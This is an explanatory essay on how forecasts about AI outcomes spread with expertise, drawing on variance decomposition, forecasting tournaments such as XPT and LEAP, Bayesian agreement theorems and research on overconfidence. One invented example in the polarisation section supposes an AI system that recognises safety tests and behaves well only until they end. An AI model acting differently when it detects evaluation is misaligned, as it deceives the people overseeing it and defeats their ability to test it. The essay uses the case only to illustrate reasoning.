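# Does Uncertainty About AI Outcomes Widen or Narrow as People Gain Expertise?

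## What spread, confidence and expertise mean here

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) vary widely, even among people who work on it. Some expect AI to surpass human experts at nearly everything within a few years, while others expect a useful but ordinary technology. They differ as much over whether it could cause a catastrophe. Researchers have collected such forecasts for more than a decade, at first mostly from computer scientists and later also from economists, policy specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. A recurring dispute is whether learning more about AI makes forecasts more or less spread out. "Spread out" can refer to two quantities, which can move in opposite directions.

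In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked several groups what percentage of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 will be in vehicles that need no human intervention while driving themselves, and told them that the share was then about 0.27%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three engineers answer 5%, 20% and 50%, and each thinks the truth is very unlikely to be more than three percentage points from their own answer. Three city transport planners answer 14%, 15% and 16%, but each allows for anything between 2% and 60%. The engineers disagree more with each other, but each planner is less sure of their own answer, so either group could be called more uncertain.

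*Within-person uncertainty* is how wide a range of outcomes one forecaster thinks possible. *Between-person disagreement* is how far apart the central forecasts of a group's members are. Here the planners have more within-person uncertainty, and the engineers have more between-person disagreement. A common measure of both is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For one person, it spans the middle half of their probability distribution, and for a group, it spans the middle half of the members' central forecasts. Readers easily confuse the two because both are reported as ranges such as "from 9% to 30%".

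### Splitting the total

Averaging the probability distributions of everyone in a group gives a *pooled distribution*, which contains both kinds of spread. A theorem called the law of total variance splits it exactly:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the original units. The first term on the right is within-person uncertainty and the second is between-person disagreement. The split is exact because the difference between an outcome and the group's mean equals the difference between the outcome and the forecaster's own mean, plus the difference between the forecaster's mean and the group's. Squaring that sum and averaging gives the two terms and a cross term that equals zero.

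Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer the robotaxi question. Ana's distribution has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, so its variance is 25. Ben's has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. The within-person uncertainty is the average of these variances, 125. Each mean is 10 points from their midpoint, so the variance of the means is 100. The total variance is 225, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 15 points, and within-person uncertainty makes up 56% of that variance.

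If Ana and Ben both read up on the subject and each only becomes surer of the original view, their means might stay at 10% and 30% while both standard deviations fall to 3 points. The first term then drops to 9 and the second stays at 100. Between-person disagreement rises from 44% of the total to 92%, although Ana and Ben are as far apart as before. A percentage share alone therefore can't show whether disagreement grew, and readers also need the sizes of both terms.

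On a yes-or-no question, a person's probability p expresses all of their uncertainty, and the variance of the outcome (counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't) is p(1 − p). If Ana says 10% and Ben says 30%, the average individual variance is 0.15 and the variance of the means is only 0.01. About 94% of the total then counts as within-person, even though Ben's figure is three times Ana's. Murphy and colleagues apply the split only to questions on which forecasters could give a range. For something like the chance of human extinction, looking directly at how far people's probabilities differ is more informative.

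Even where people give ranges, the calculation needs some guesswork. Forecasters in Murphy and colleagues' survey usually state their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three numbers, average the curves, and then split the variance. The curve is a beta distribution if the quantity has both a floor and a ceiling, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution if it has only one of them. Variance depends heavily on the tails, which nobody stated. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this and also report two simpler measures. The interquartile range of the experts' central forecasts captures disagreement alone. The median 25th percentile and median 75th percentile across the group are a rough guide to how wide a range people give.

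That last measure can mislead. If three forecasters give middle ranges of 5–40%, 10–12% and 20–22%, the median lower end is 10% and the median upper end is 22%, which suggests a typical range 12 points wide. But one of the actual ranges is 35 points wide and the other two are each 2 points wide.

A 95% confidence interval around a group's median forecast describes how much the median might have differed if the researchers had happened to recruit other people from the same population. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people, so a thousand forecasters who disagree widely can still have a narrow interval. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader remarked on how narrow such intervals looked, and another explained that they leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty.

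### Points and ratios

How much two people disagree also depends on the scale. Estimates of 10% and 40% are 30 percentage points apart, and the higher is 4 times the lower. Estimates of 0.001% and 1% are only about 1 point apart, but the higher is 1,000 times the lower. The second pair is therefore much further apart on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points suit decisions about how much to spend on prevention, because expected losses grow in proportion to probability. On that scale, a move from 10% to 40% matters about thirty times as much as a move from 0.001% to 1%. Ratios are better for comparing how differently two people read the evidence, because by Bayes' rule evidence multiplies the odds. Moving someone from 10% to 40% takes evidence that is 6 times as likely to turn up if the event is coming as if it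 isn't, while moving someone from 0.001% to 1% takes evidence that is about 1,000 times as likely.

Choosing points or ratios can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose one group's answers run from 0.01% to 1% and another's from 1% to 30%. The second group's range is wider in percentage points (29 against about 1), but the first group's is wider as a ratio (100-fold against 30-fold). This can happen whenever one group's forecasts are well below another's, which is common for rare disasters. The gap between two groups can also grow in points while it shrinks as a ratio. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes gaps between groups in both units in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

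### Confidence and width

A stated range means little without its probability. If a person's beliefs follow a bell curve, the range they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth is about 2.4 times as wide as the one they give a 50% chance. People have good *calibration* when their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so their 25th-to-75th-percentile ranges should contain the truth half the time. If someone's ranges contain it only a quarter of the time, the ranges are too narrow, which is called *overprecision*.

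Stated confidence is how sure people feel about their own judgment, and it need not depend on how wide a range of outcomes they predict. A statistician gives every number on a fair die an equal chance and is entirely confident in that wide distribution. A novice with a hunch that the die will land on six gives a narrower distribution, but might abandon it after a few rolls. An economist could likewise be very confident that nobody can predict AI's effect on wages to within ten points. So a survey finding that experts feel more confident than laypeople doesn't show whether the experts' ranges are narrower.

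The distinction also matters for a single probability. Two people may both give an event a 50% chance, one after years of study and the other after little thought. The difference shows only when new evidence arrives, because the second person should usually change their estimate more.

### Who counts as an expert

"Expert" is also hard to define. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger calls it an amorphous concept without a good definition. At least four kinds of knowledge could matter for forecasts about AI.

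People who build AI systems know how training works and often see unpublished results. People who study AI risk have spent the most time on how such systems might escape control or help someone do harm. Specialists in a field that AI affects, such as economics, know how contracts, regulation, habits and the cost of reorganising a firm can influence the effect of a capable machine on employment or growth. Forecasting skill differs from this subject knowledge because it is the ability to turn scattered information into accurate probabilities, even on subjects new to the forecaster.

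People with proven forecasting skill are usually called *superforecasters*. Murphy and colleagues use the term for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their record is mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. How far their skill carries over to questions about AI, or about the year 2100, is an empirical question.

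One person can have several of these kinds of expertise, but having one is weak evidence of having another. In the robotaxi question, for example, an engineer may know precisely when the sensors will cope with snow but have no better idea than anyone else when Boston will issue licences. *Domain expert* here means someone with professional knowledge of the subject being forecast, whether or not they have a forecasting record.

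### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Much of the evidence comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to collect and improve forecasts. The older project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022. It covered threats to humanity this century, including AI, nuclear war, engineered and natural pandemics, and climate change.

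The tournament had 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts, while other accounts reverse the two figures. The organisers wrote to academic labs, companies and think tanks and asked contacts to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied, and analysts used their publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert and in what field. The organisers recruited more experts on AI than on climate change because more of the questions concerned AI. Karger acknowledges that this was a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project, so it can't represent experts in general.

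Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate and revision. Finally each team saw the forecasts of other teams and could update once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), and they wrote out their reasons at every stage. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe the design as a hybrid of forecasting and persuasion, because participants also had an incentive to share their best arguments.

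Everyone answered a core set of questions on the probability of catastrophe and of extinction by dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as AI progress or the cost of the largest AI training run, and could answer more. *The Returns to Science* counts 59 questions, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* counts 172, probably because it counts each date or part of a question separately.

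For the short-run questions, the organisers set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which people expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. Because nobody could collect a bonus in 2100 or after human extinction, the organisers handled the long-run questions differently. They asked for each person's own belief without paying for accuracy, and separately paid people for predicting what superforecasters and experts would answer. Published results mostly use the unpaid beliefs.

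### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is the survey with the robotaxi question. It began in June 2025, and its organisers plan to run it monthly for at least three years. The first three rounds included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

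These categories are based on disciplines and employers, so they match the four kinds of expertise only loosely. A highly cited academic who now works at an AI company counts as industry. The policy group includes staff of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, and of Brookings, a general think tank.

Murphy and colleagues did more than XPT's organisers could to account for people missing from the sample. They started from lists of highly cited authors, contributors to leading models, conference attendees and think-tank staff. They also asked invitees to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. They then weighted the answers so that the panel resembled the original lists in age, experience, employer and other traits. One of those traits was a connection to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk.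 Among respondents, 28% had such a connection, compared with 14% of invitees. Weighting can't correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents that the researchers didn't record.

Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8. There are also prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster spent 90, and members of the public spent 29.

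Each survey has five or six questions, which come in three main formats with a scoring rule for each:

- For the probability of an event, LEAP uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected score to 0.25.
- For percentiles of a quantity, the penalty is lopsided. At the 75th percentile, guessing too low costs three times as much per point as guessing too high, so a forecaster does best by naming a value that the truth will exceed one time in four.
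- For a single best estimate, the score is the squared error.

The percentile rule matters most for measuring spread, because it gives people a reason to report ranges as wide as their actual doubt. But Murphy and colleagues point out that large prizes for the top few can tempt people to report more extreme forecasts than they believe, since an extreme forecast is more likely to come first.

Some questions will have no outside data on the closing date, so the panel's best estimates of the true value at that time will serve as the answer. From the second year, the organisers also plan to ask the same people recurring questions again, which would let them track how each person's range changes over time as well as compare experts with everyone else.

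## The view that expertise narrows uncertainty

The simplest view is that learning about a subject makes people more certain and brings their views closer together. A newcomer to AI may think almost anything is possible, while someone who has worked on it for years can rule out many outcomes and should therefore give a narrower range. Because experts are all learning about the same world, their central forecasts should also move towards each other. Probability theory supports both expectations, but only under conditions that forecasts about AI may not meet.

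### Why evidence should reduce variance

A Bayesian assigns a probability to each possibility and revises it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. The probability before the evidence is the *prior*, and the probability after it is the *posterior*. Bayesians can't expect evidence to raise or lower a probability on average, because if they expected to raise it, they should raise it now. But they can expect that the evidence will probably leave them less uncertain.

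Suppose someone puts the risk of some catastrophe at 5% before studying it closely. They see a 1 in 6 chance of finding a plausible way for it to happen, which would raise their estimate to 30%, and a 5 in 6 chance of ruling it out, which would lower their estimate to 0. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average 5%, as they must. The variance, p(1 − p), is 0.0475 before the study. Afterwards it is either 0.21 or 0, with a weighted average of 0.035. So the person should expect the variance to fall by about a quarter.

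This follows from the law of total variance, applied to one person's possible future opinions instead of a group's current ones. The person's current variance equals the expected variance after the study plus the variance of the estimates they might end up with. In the example, 0.0475 = 0.035 + 0.0125. The last term can't be negative, so expected variance never rises, and it falls whenever the evidence might change the person's estimate.

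But in the bad case the variance rises to 0.21, more than four times its starting value, and the person is right to be less sure because they have learned something important. The average is over the findings that might turn up rather than over people. If a hundred people read the same research and it reveals a plausible route to catastrophe, all hundred go from 5% to 30%, and a survey would find every well-informed person more uncertain than the public. A single question on which experts are less sure than laypeople therefore doesn't refute the argument. The average also depends on the learner's own estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of bad news, so uncertainty may not narrow on average for someone whose estimate is badly wrong.

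Uncertainty can narrow more dependably when people forecast a quantity. Suppose a person's forecast for the robotaxi share follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. They then see an independent estimate whose errors also follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. If they know how large those errors are, the standard deviation of their own forecast falls to about 7 points, whatever the estimate turns out to be.

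### Why people should come to agree

Like Ana and Ben, people can become more certain without their opinions getting any closer. Two theorems give reasons to expect agreement. One applies to people who start with different opinions and see the same evidence, and the other to people who start with the same opinions and see different evidence.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the theorem about shared evidence in 1962. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, it applies to two people who watch the same stream of data indefinitely and update by Bayes' rule. They may disagree about how likely things are, but neither may give zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Both can then be certain that their forecasts of all future data will converge. The statistician Giovanni Parmigiani, in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*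 (2012), sums up this limit on their disagreement as being "not too opinionated".

QuantEcon illustrates this with a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin. At first the sceptic gives heads an 11% chance and the optimist gives it 89%. Each treats these opinions as if they were worth nine earlier tosses, so after n real tosses the gap between them is 7/(n + 9), which is 78 points at the start and about 1 point after 600 tosses. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, both end up within two points of the truth. (For a coin with one fixed bias, the guarantee strictly comes from a related theorem.)

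Their forecasts of longer sequences converge more slowly, and the theorem sets no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon also tracks the largest gap between their probabilities for any event in the remaining tosses. That gap falls only from 0.99 to 0.23 over the 600 tosses, and cutting it to 0.023 would take roughly 60,000.

The condition about zero probability is also stricter than it sounds. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads exactly half the time and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time, both think that every finite run of heads and tails is possible. But each assigns zero probability to the other's long-run frequency, so no number of tosses will make their estimates agree.

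*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves the theorem about different evidence. If two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are *common knowledge*, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have different private information. Common knowledge means that both people know both posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

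To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's probability is 70%. Then Ana's private information would lead her to 70% in every situation that her and Ben's common knowledge leaves open, so the average over those situations is also 70%. The same reasoning applies to Ben's probability. Since they share a prior, they are both averaging the probability of the same event over the same situations, so they can't get different answers.

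Aumann's illustration also uses a coin. Two people start out thinking every possible bias equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One sees heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But someone who had seen three heads and a tail would also say 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other has had, one exchange may not be enough, and they have to keep announcing revised figures until they agree. They may still disagree if they stop early. Aumann describes a case in which one person says 1/2 and the other 1/3, and both know both figures, but one isn't sure that the other knows them.

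On this view, another expert's forecast is evidence. In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call knowledge of someone's opinion a "powerful summary" of everything that person knows. An academic who hears that an engineer at an AI company expects rapid progress should therefore move towards the engineer's forecast, even if the engineer can't reveal why.

AI experts often know each other's forecasts and still disagree, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must fail for them. Aumann was unsure about assuming equal priors, and noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree "heartily" about probabilities. Their priors may differ, or each may think the other makes systematic errors in weighing evidence, and so not treat the other's forecast as a reliable summary of what they know. The disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which is the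 cause. In some models, more information even increases disagreement between careful Bayesians.

### What success looks like

Weather forecasting is probably the best example of expertise narrowing uncertainty. Forecasters make similar predictions every day and learn within a day or so whether they were right.

From August 1972 to March 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler had four forecasters at the US National Weather Service's Denver office, with an average of 26 years of experience, give probabilities for the next high and low temperatures. Their paper, *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), compared the forecasts with what anyone could have worked out from the previous five years' temperatures for the same month. The forecasters' central estimates missed by 3.8°F on average, while the historical median missed by 8.9°F.

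Two of the four forecasters gave ranges that they thought had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the temperature. Over 132 forecasts, the ranges contained it 45.5% and 73.5% of the time. They were less than half as wide as ranges based on past temperatures (6.2°F against 14.8°F for the 50% range, and 11.7°F against 24.2°F for the 75% range). So these forecasters had much less within-person uncertainty than someone who knew only the local climate, and they were calibrated well enough to justify most of that confidence.

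Weather forecasters also tend to agree with each other. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found high accuracy and high agreement in forecasts of temperature and precipitation. Results differed much more between tasks than between forecasters, and a task's predictability was an excellent guide to the accuracy of its forecasts. This suggests that the forecasters did well in large part because the weather they were forecasting was predictable.

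Even the experienced professionals in Denver were sometimes overconfident. For the other two forecasters, the experimenters fixed the width of each range, and the forecasters estimated how likely it was to contain the temperature. On average, they gave a 60% chance to ranges that contained it 46% of the time, and an 80% chance to ranges that contained it 66% of the time. The pair who chose their own widths did worse on forecasts for 24 hours ahead than on those for 12 hours. They made the 24-hour ranges barely wider, so their 50% ranges contained the temperature only 39.4% of the time. The study had only four forecasters, which is a small sample.

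### The need for regularity and feedback

The main objection is that weather is an unusually good subject for developing expertise. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who studied experts such as physicists found real skill, while those who studied clinical psychologists found little. The professions that did well in Shanteau's review included chess masters, livestock judges and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly despite their experience.

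Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a similar conclusion from opposite starting points. Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They agreed that two conditions are necessary for skilled intuition:

- The environment must be regular, so that the signs a person can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next.
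- The person must have enough opportunity to learn those signs, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular because good play reliably improves the odds, even though a good player can lose any one hand. They put long-term political forecasting at the other extreme, citing Philip Tetlock's study of expert forecasts, in which highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

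Even if the objection is right, experts' ranges could still narrow. Kahneman and Klein point out that people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, not on how good it is, so a lot of weak and repetitive evidence can make someone very sure. Years of reading about AI risk could in principle have this effect. An expert might become more confident with each article, even though most repeat the same few arguments and no outcome has tested them. Within-person uncertainty would fall, but calibration would get worse. If the experts all read the same articles, they might even come to agree.

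The objection is limited because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitive judgment, and people can also forecast by calculation. An engineer who has never watched a bridge fall can use well-tested laws to calculate the load at which a new one would collapse. But no comparably well-tested theory connects the properties of an AI system to its effects on society, so long-range forecasts about AI depend much more on judgment.

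### Which questions about AI qualify

Questions about AI differ greatly in how much feedback they give forecasters. Scores on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test problems for AI systems, give more than most. A forecaster can predict the best score six months ahead, find out whether the prediction was right, and repeat this with dozens of benchmarks. Benchmark scores therefore meet the feedback condition, but their regularity is less certain. A forecaster who has learned how quickly scores usually rise may be wrong when a new training method changes the pace, and only a record of past forecasts can show how often that happens.

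Economic questions fall somewhere in between. The robotaxi share can be measured every year, but a forecast for 2030 can be checked only once, and a few annual figures give forecasters far less practice than the thousands of days a weather forecaster gets. The effect of AI on wages is harder still, because economists can disagree about how much of a change AI caused even after wage data arrive, so the feedback is neither rapid nor unequivocal.

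Forecasters get almost no feedback on the risk of human extinction by 2100, because each safe year is weak evidence and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.1%, and both spread it evenly over the years from 2027. The more worried forecaster still gives humanity about a 99.86% chance of surviving any given year. After one safe year, an observer who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should raise their confidence in the less worried one only from 50% to about 50.04%.

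### Could short-range practice help?

Defenders of the view can reply that forecasters don't need to wait until 2100, because short-range questions can train their judgment for longer ones. Practice on questions about AI's progress over the next year might teach people to notice when their ranges are too narrow and show them which kinds of argument tend to fail. Long-range forecasts also often depend on intermediate questions, such as whether AI systems can do research unsupervised, and some of these will have answers within years.

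Practice on short-range AI questions helps with long-range ones only if the skill carries over, and Kahneman and Klein give reasons to doubt that it does. They think expertise is usually *fractionated*, meaning that professionals are skilled at some tasks in their field but not at others that look similar. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but be much worse at spotting fraud. In Kahneman's view, finance professionals and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and very little on long-term ones, so short-term success can make them overconfident about the long term. Practice on short-range AI questions might likewise make people more confident about long-range outcomes without making them better at predicting them.

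The reply would be convincing if people who forecast AI well one year ahead also did better than others five or ten years ahead, and widened their ranges enough as the horizon grew. The Denver forecasters did not widen their ranges enough when they forecast 24 hours ahead instead of 12.

The short-range questions would also have to bear on what people disagree about. Suppose two forecasters have scored well on AI progress for years, and both give a 90% chance that AI will surpass human researchers by 2040. One thinks such systems would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the other thinks 30%. If that is the only route to extinction they consider, their overall estimates are 0.9% and 27%. Practice has led them to agree on how fast AI will improve, but their risk estimates still differ by a factor of 30, and further benchmark results won't narrow that gap unless the two expect different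 results.

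## The view that expertise widens uncertainty

The opposite view is that people's forecasts differ more as they learn about AI. Newcomers give similar answers because they all know the same few things, while people who study the subject read different papers, talk to different colleagues and work on different systems. Some also find the subject more complicated than it looked and become less sure of their own forecasts. Disagreement can grow even among careful Bayesians, so the case for that part of the view is fairly strong. The argument that individuals become less sure is weaker, because it depends mostly on their having been too confident earlier.

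### How private evidence drives people apart

A short derivation shows how people who start in full agreement can come to disagree as they learn. It is an illustration made for this text, based on standard mathematics rather than data on real forecasters.

Everyone begins with the same bell-curve forecast of some quantity, with variance T. Each person then sees n signals that nobody else sees. Each signal is the true value plus a random error with variance S, and the errors are independent. A Bayesian's new central forecast is a weighted average of the starting forecast and the average signal. The weight on the signals is

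w = nT / (S + nT)

This weight is 0 with no signals and approaches 1 as they accumulate. The uncertainty that remains is

within-person variance = T(1 − w) = TS / (S + nT)

It falls with every signal, as the argument about expected variance in the previous section would suggest.

People with the same number of signals differ only because their errors differ. The average of n errors has a variance of S/n, and each person's forecast moves by only a fraction w of that average. So

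between-person variance = w² × S/n = nT²S / (S + nT)²

The table sets T at 1 and S at 4, so that one signal is much less informative than what everybody already believes.

| Signals per person (n) | Within-person variance | Between-person variance | Total | Disagreement's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 33% |
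| 16 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 44% |
| 36 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 47% |

Disagreement starts at zero because people with no evidence of their own all repeat the shared starting forecast. It peaks at n = S/T, here four signals, when each person weights the starting forecast and their own evidence equally. It then falls as more evidence brings everyone closer to the truth. In the robotaxi question, if one unit is ten percentage points, newcomers would all give the same central forecast, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. After four signals, each person's own standard deviation would be about 7 points, and the standard deviation of central forecasts across people would be 5 points.

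So a survey could find that moderately informed people disagree more than beginners, even though each of them has justifiably become more certain. Total uncertainty falls throughout, so the pooled distribution narrows even while their views diverge.

Disagreement peaks later when the evidence is weaker. If the error variance of each signal were 100 times the starting variance, disagreement would keep growing until each person had seen 100 signals. Evidence about human extinction by 2100 is probably very weak in this sense, so disagreement might still be growing even among people who have studied the question for years.

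The model also leaves out that real forecasters share much of their evidence. If all the signals were public and everyone read them the same way, nobody would disagree. People would also agree if they told each other their forecasts and how many signals each forecast was based on. AI researchers read many of the same papers and see the same benchmark scores, although those at AI companies also see unpublished results. This shared evidence should make them disagree less than people in the model do.

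### A ceiling on disagreement

In the model, between-person variance equals w times within-person variance. Since w is always below 1, disagreement between people always makes up less than half of the total variance.

A more general argument for this ceiling doesn't require bell curves or private signals. For any group, the average squared error of its members equals the variance of their central forecasts plus the squared error of the group's average forecast. Their average squared error is therefore always at least as large as the variance between them. If people's stated variances match their squared errors over many questions, disagreement can't usually exceed within-person variance.

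After their reading, for example, Ana and Ben had central forecasts of 10% and 30%, each with a standard deviation of 3 points, or a variance of 9. If the true value is 20%, both miss by 10 points and their average squared error is 100. Any other true value makes the average larger. An observer can therefore tell, without waiting for 2030, that their stated variances are much too small.

Murphy and colleagues calculated disagreement's share for questions in LEAP, so researchers can compare it with the ceiling of one half. A share above half on one question could be chance, but shares that are often above half need another explanation. People may have started from different priors, their answers may contain random noise (from haste, for example), or their ranges may be overprecise. In all three cases, the stated ranges are too narrow for the group's errors.

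### When people read the same evidence differently

Disagreement can also last when all the evidence is public. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) models two Bayesians who see the same endless stream of signals but aren't completely sure what the signals mean.

In an invented example with their structure, researchers repeatedly test a method for making AI systems safe. Ana thinks the systems will pass 80% of the tests if the method works and 20% if it doesn't. Ben expects 75% and 25%. Each is almost certain that these figures are right to within about a percentage point, but allows a tiny chance that the tests provide no evidence about whether the method works. At first, Ana gives the method a 1/3 chance of working, and Ben gives it 2/3.

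If the systems pass 80% of the tests in the long run, Ana becomes nearly certain that the method works. Ben thought 80% was almost impossible whether or not the method worked, so Ben decides the tests are uninformative and stays at 2/3. If the systems pass 75%, Ben becomes nearly certain and Ana stays at 1/3. If they pass 50%, neither learns anything. Whatever the result, at least one of them keeps their starting opinion, and the two probabilities stay at least 1/3 apart. Before the tests, each is almost sure that they will learn whether the method works and that the other won't.

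Doubting the evidence like this isn't necessarily stubborn. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, nuclear residue at three sites in a country would be strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere would suggest the measurements were wrong. They also describe economists who disagree about how much peers affect people's behaviour. Those who think the effect is small will tend to distrust the data or methods of a study that finds a large one.

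This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which concerns forecasts of future data. Ana and Ben come to agree about how many future tests the systems will pass, but they disagree about what the passes mean. AI forecasters could similarly come to agree about next year's benchmark scores while disagreeing as much as ever about whether those scores make a catastrophe more likely.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, for every model in which people would eventually agree, some tiny amount of doubt about the signals is enough to keep their beliefs far apart, but the doubt must have the right form. In their main example, large disagreements survive if the probability of surprising signal frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off as quickly as in a bell curve. With a bell curve, a surprising frequency is still vastly more likely under one hypothesis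 than under the other, so both people draw the same conclusion. Nobody knows which form better describes AI experts' doubts about their evidence.

### When the same result pushes people in opposite directions

Ana and Ben never moved in opposite directions after the same result, though doing so can be reasonable. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) examines how a hypothesis and a piece of data can be connected through other facts. It shows that two people with opposing beliefs should sometimes both become more confident in their own beliefs after seeing the same data, and sometimes both become less confident.

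Suppose an AI system gets a perfect score on a safety test. A safe system has a 20% chance of doing this, because it sometimes makes innocent mistakes. An unsafe system that can't recognise a test has a 5% chance, and an unsafe system that can recognise one, and behaves well until it is over, has an 80% chance. Ana thinks there is a 70% chance that the system is safe and is sure that it can't recognise tests, while Ben thinks there is a 30% chance that it is safe and is sure that it can. By Bayes' rule, the perfect score raises Ana's estimate to about 90% and lowers Ben's to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but people who disagree about AI risk often also disagree about background facts, such as whether a system can recognise tests.

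Jern, Chang and Kemp's earlier *Bayesian Belief Polarization* found in simulations that such cases were relatively common among the models it considered. The simulations don't show how common they are among real experts, which depends on how often experts differ over the relevant background facts.

These models don't explain polarisation that people can predict. Bayesians can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction, so Ana and Ben couldn't have known in advance which way the test would move them. But people often can predict how their views will change. Someone who joins a group that worries about AI, for example, may well expect to become more worried. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable shifts like this can also be rational, but only if we reject some standard Bayesian assumptions.

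### Knowing a little

The models so far explain why disagreement might grow or last, but they give little reason for an individual's range to widen. Research in psychology suggests that it could widen if beginners become too confident, because gaining real expertise may then mean learning to be less sure.

In four of the six studies in *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018), people learned to make judgments from several imperfect clues, for example by diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from patients' symptoms, and found out after each case whether they were right. They weren't overconfident at first, but after a few cases they formed theories about how to make the diagnosis, many of them wrong, and their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Duke, in *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, cites figures from a magazine article about the research.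 At the start, participants were right 55% of the time and thought they were right 50% of the time. Soon afterwards, they were still right less than 60% of the time but thought they were right 73% of the time.

Those figures show that the beginners' within-person uncertainty had fallen below what their skill justified. Someone who gives themselves a 50% chance of being right has a variance, p(1 − p), of 0.25. A calibrated learner would have become only slightly surer, reaching 60% and a variance of 0.24. At 73% the variance is about 0.20, so a learner who had become that confident should then have grown less certain.

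But the participants' uncertainty mostly didn't widen again. As later cases contradicted their theories, their confidence levelled off while their accuracy slowly improved, and then their confidence began to rise again. In the other two studies, which compared people of different ages, self-rated financial knowledge followed a similar path. It was much higher among older young adults than among the youngest, stayed roughly level until late adulthood, and then rose again. Measured knowledge rose slowly and steadily throughout. So the research supports the claim that beginners are too confident, but not the popular idea that confidence collapses as people become experts.

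Introductory teaching can produce a similar effect. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning (2025) asked students about made-up finance terms. Students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed to know more of these terms than students in another class, and were more confident that they could answer questions about them, even with a reward at stake. In *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise*, Patton and Dunning (2026) found the same pattern in a psychology and law class, where 83% of the students claimed some knowledge of invented concepts. Some of the effect remained two years later.

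The students hadn't been randomly assigned to their classes, so the groups might have differed in other ways. But Atir and Dunning also ran two experiments that randomly assigned people to a short lesson on GPS or on something else. The GPS lesson had the same effect. It made people feel more expert and gave them a rough understanding that they could use to come up with a plausible but wrong meaning for a term they had never seen.

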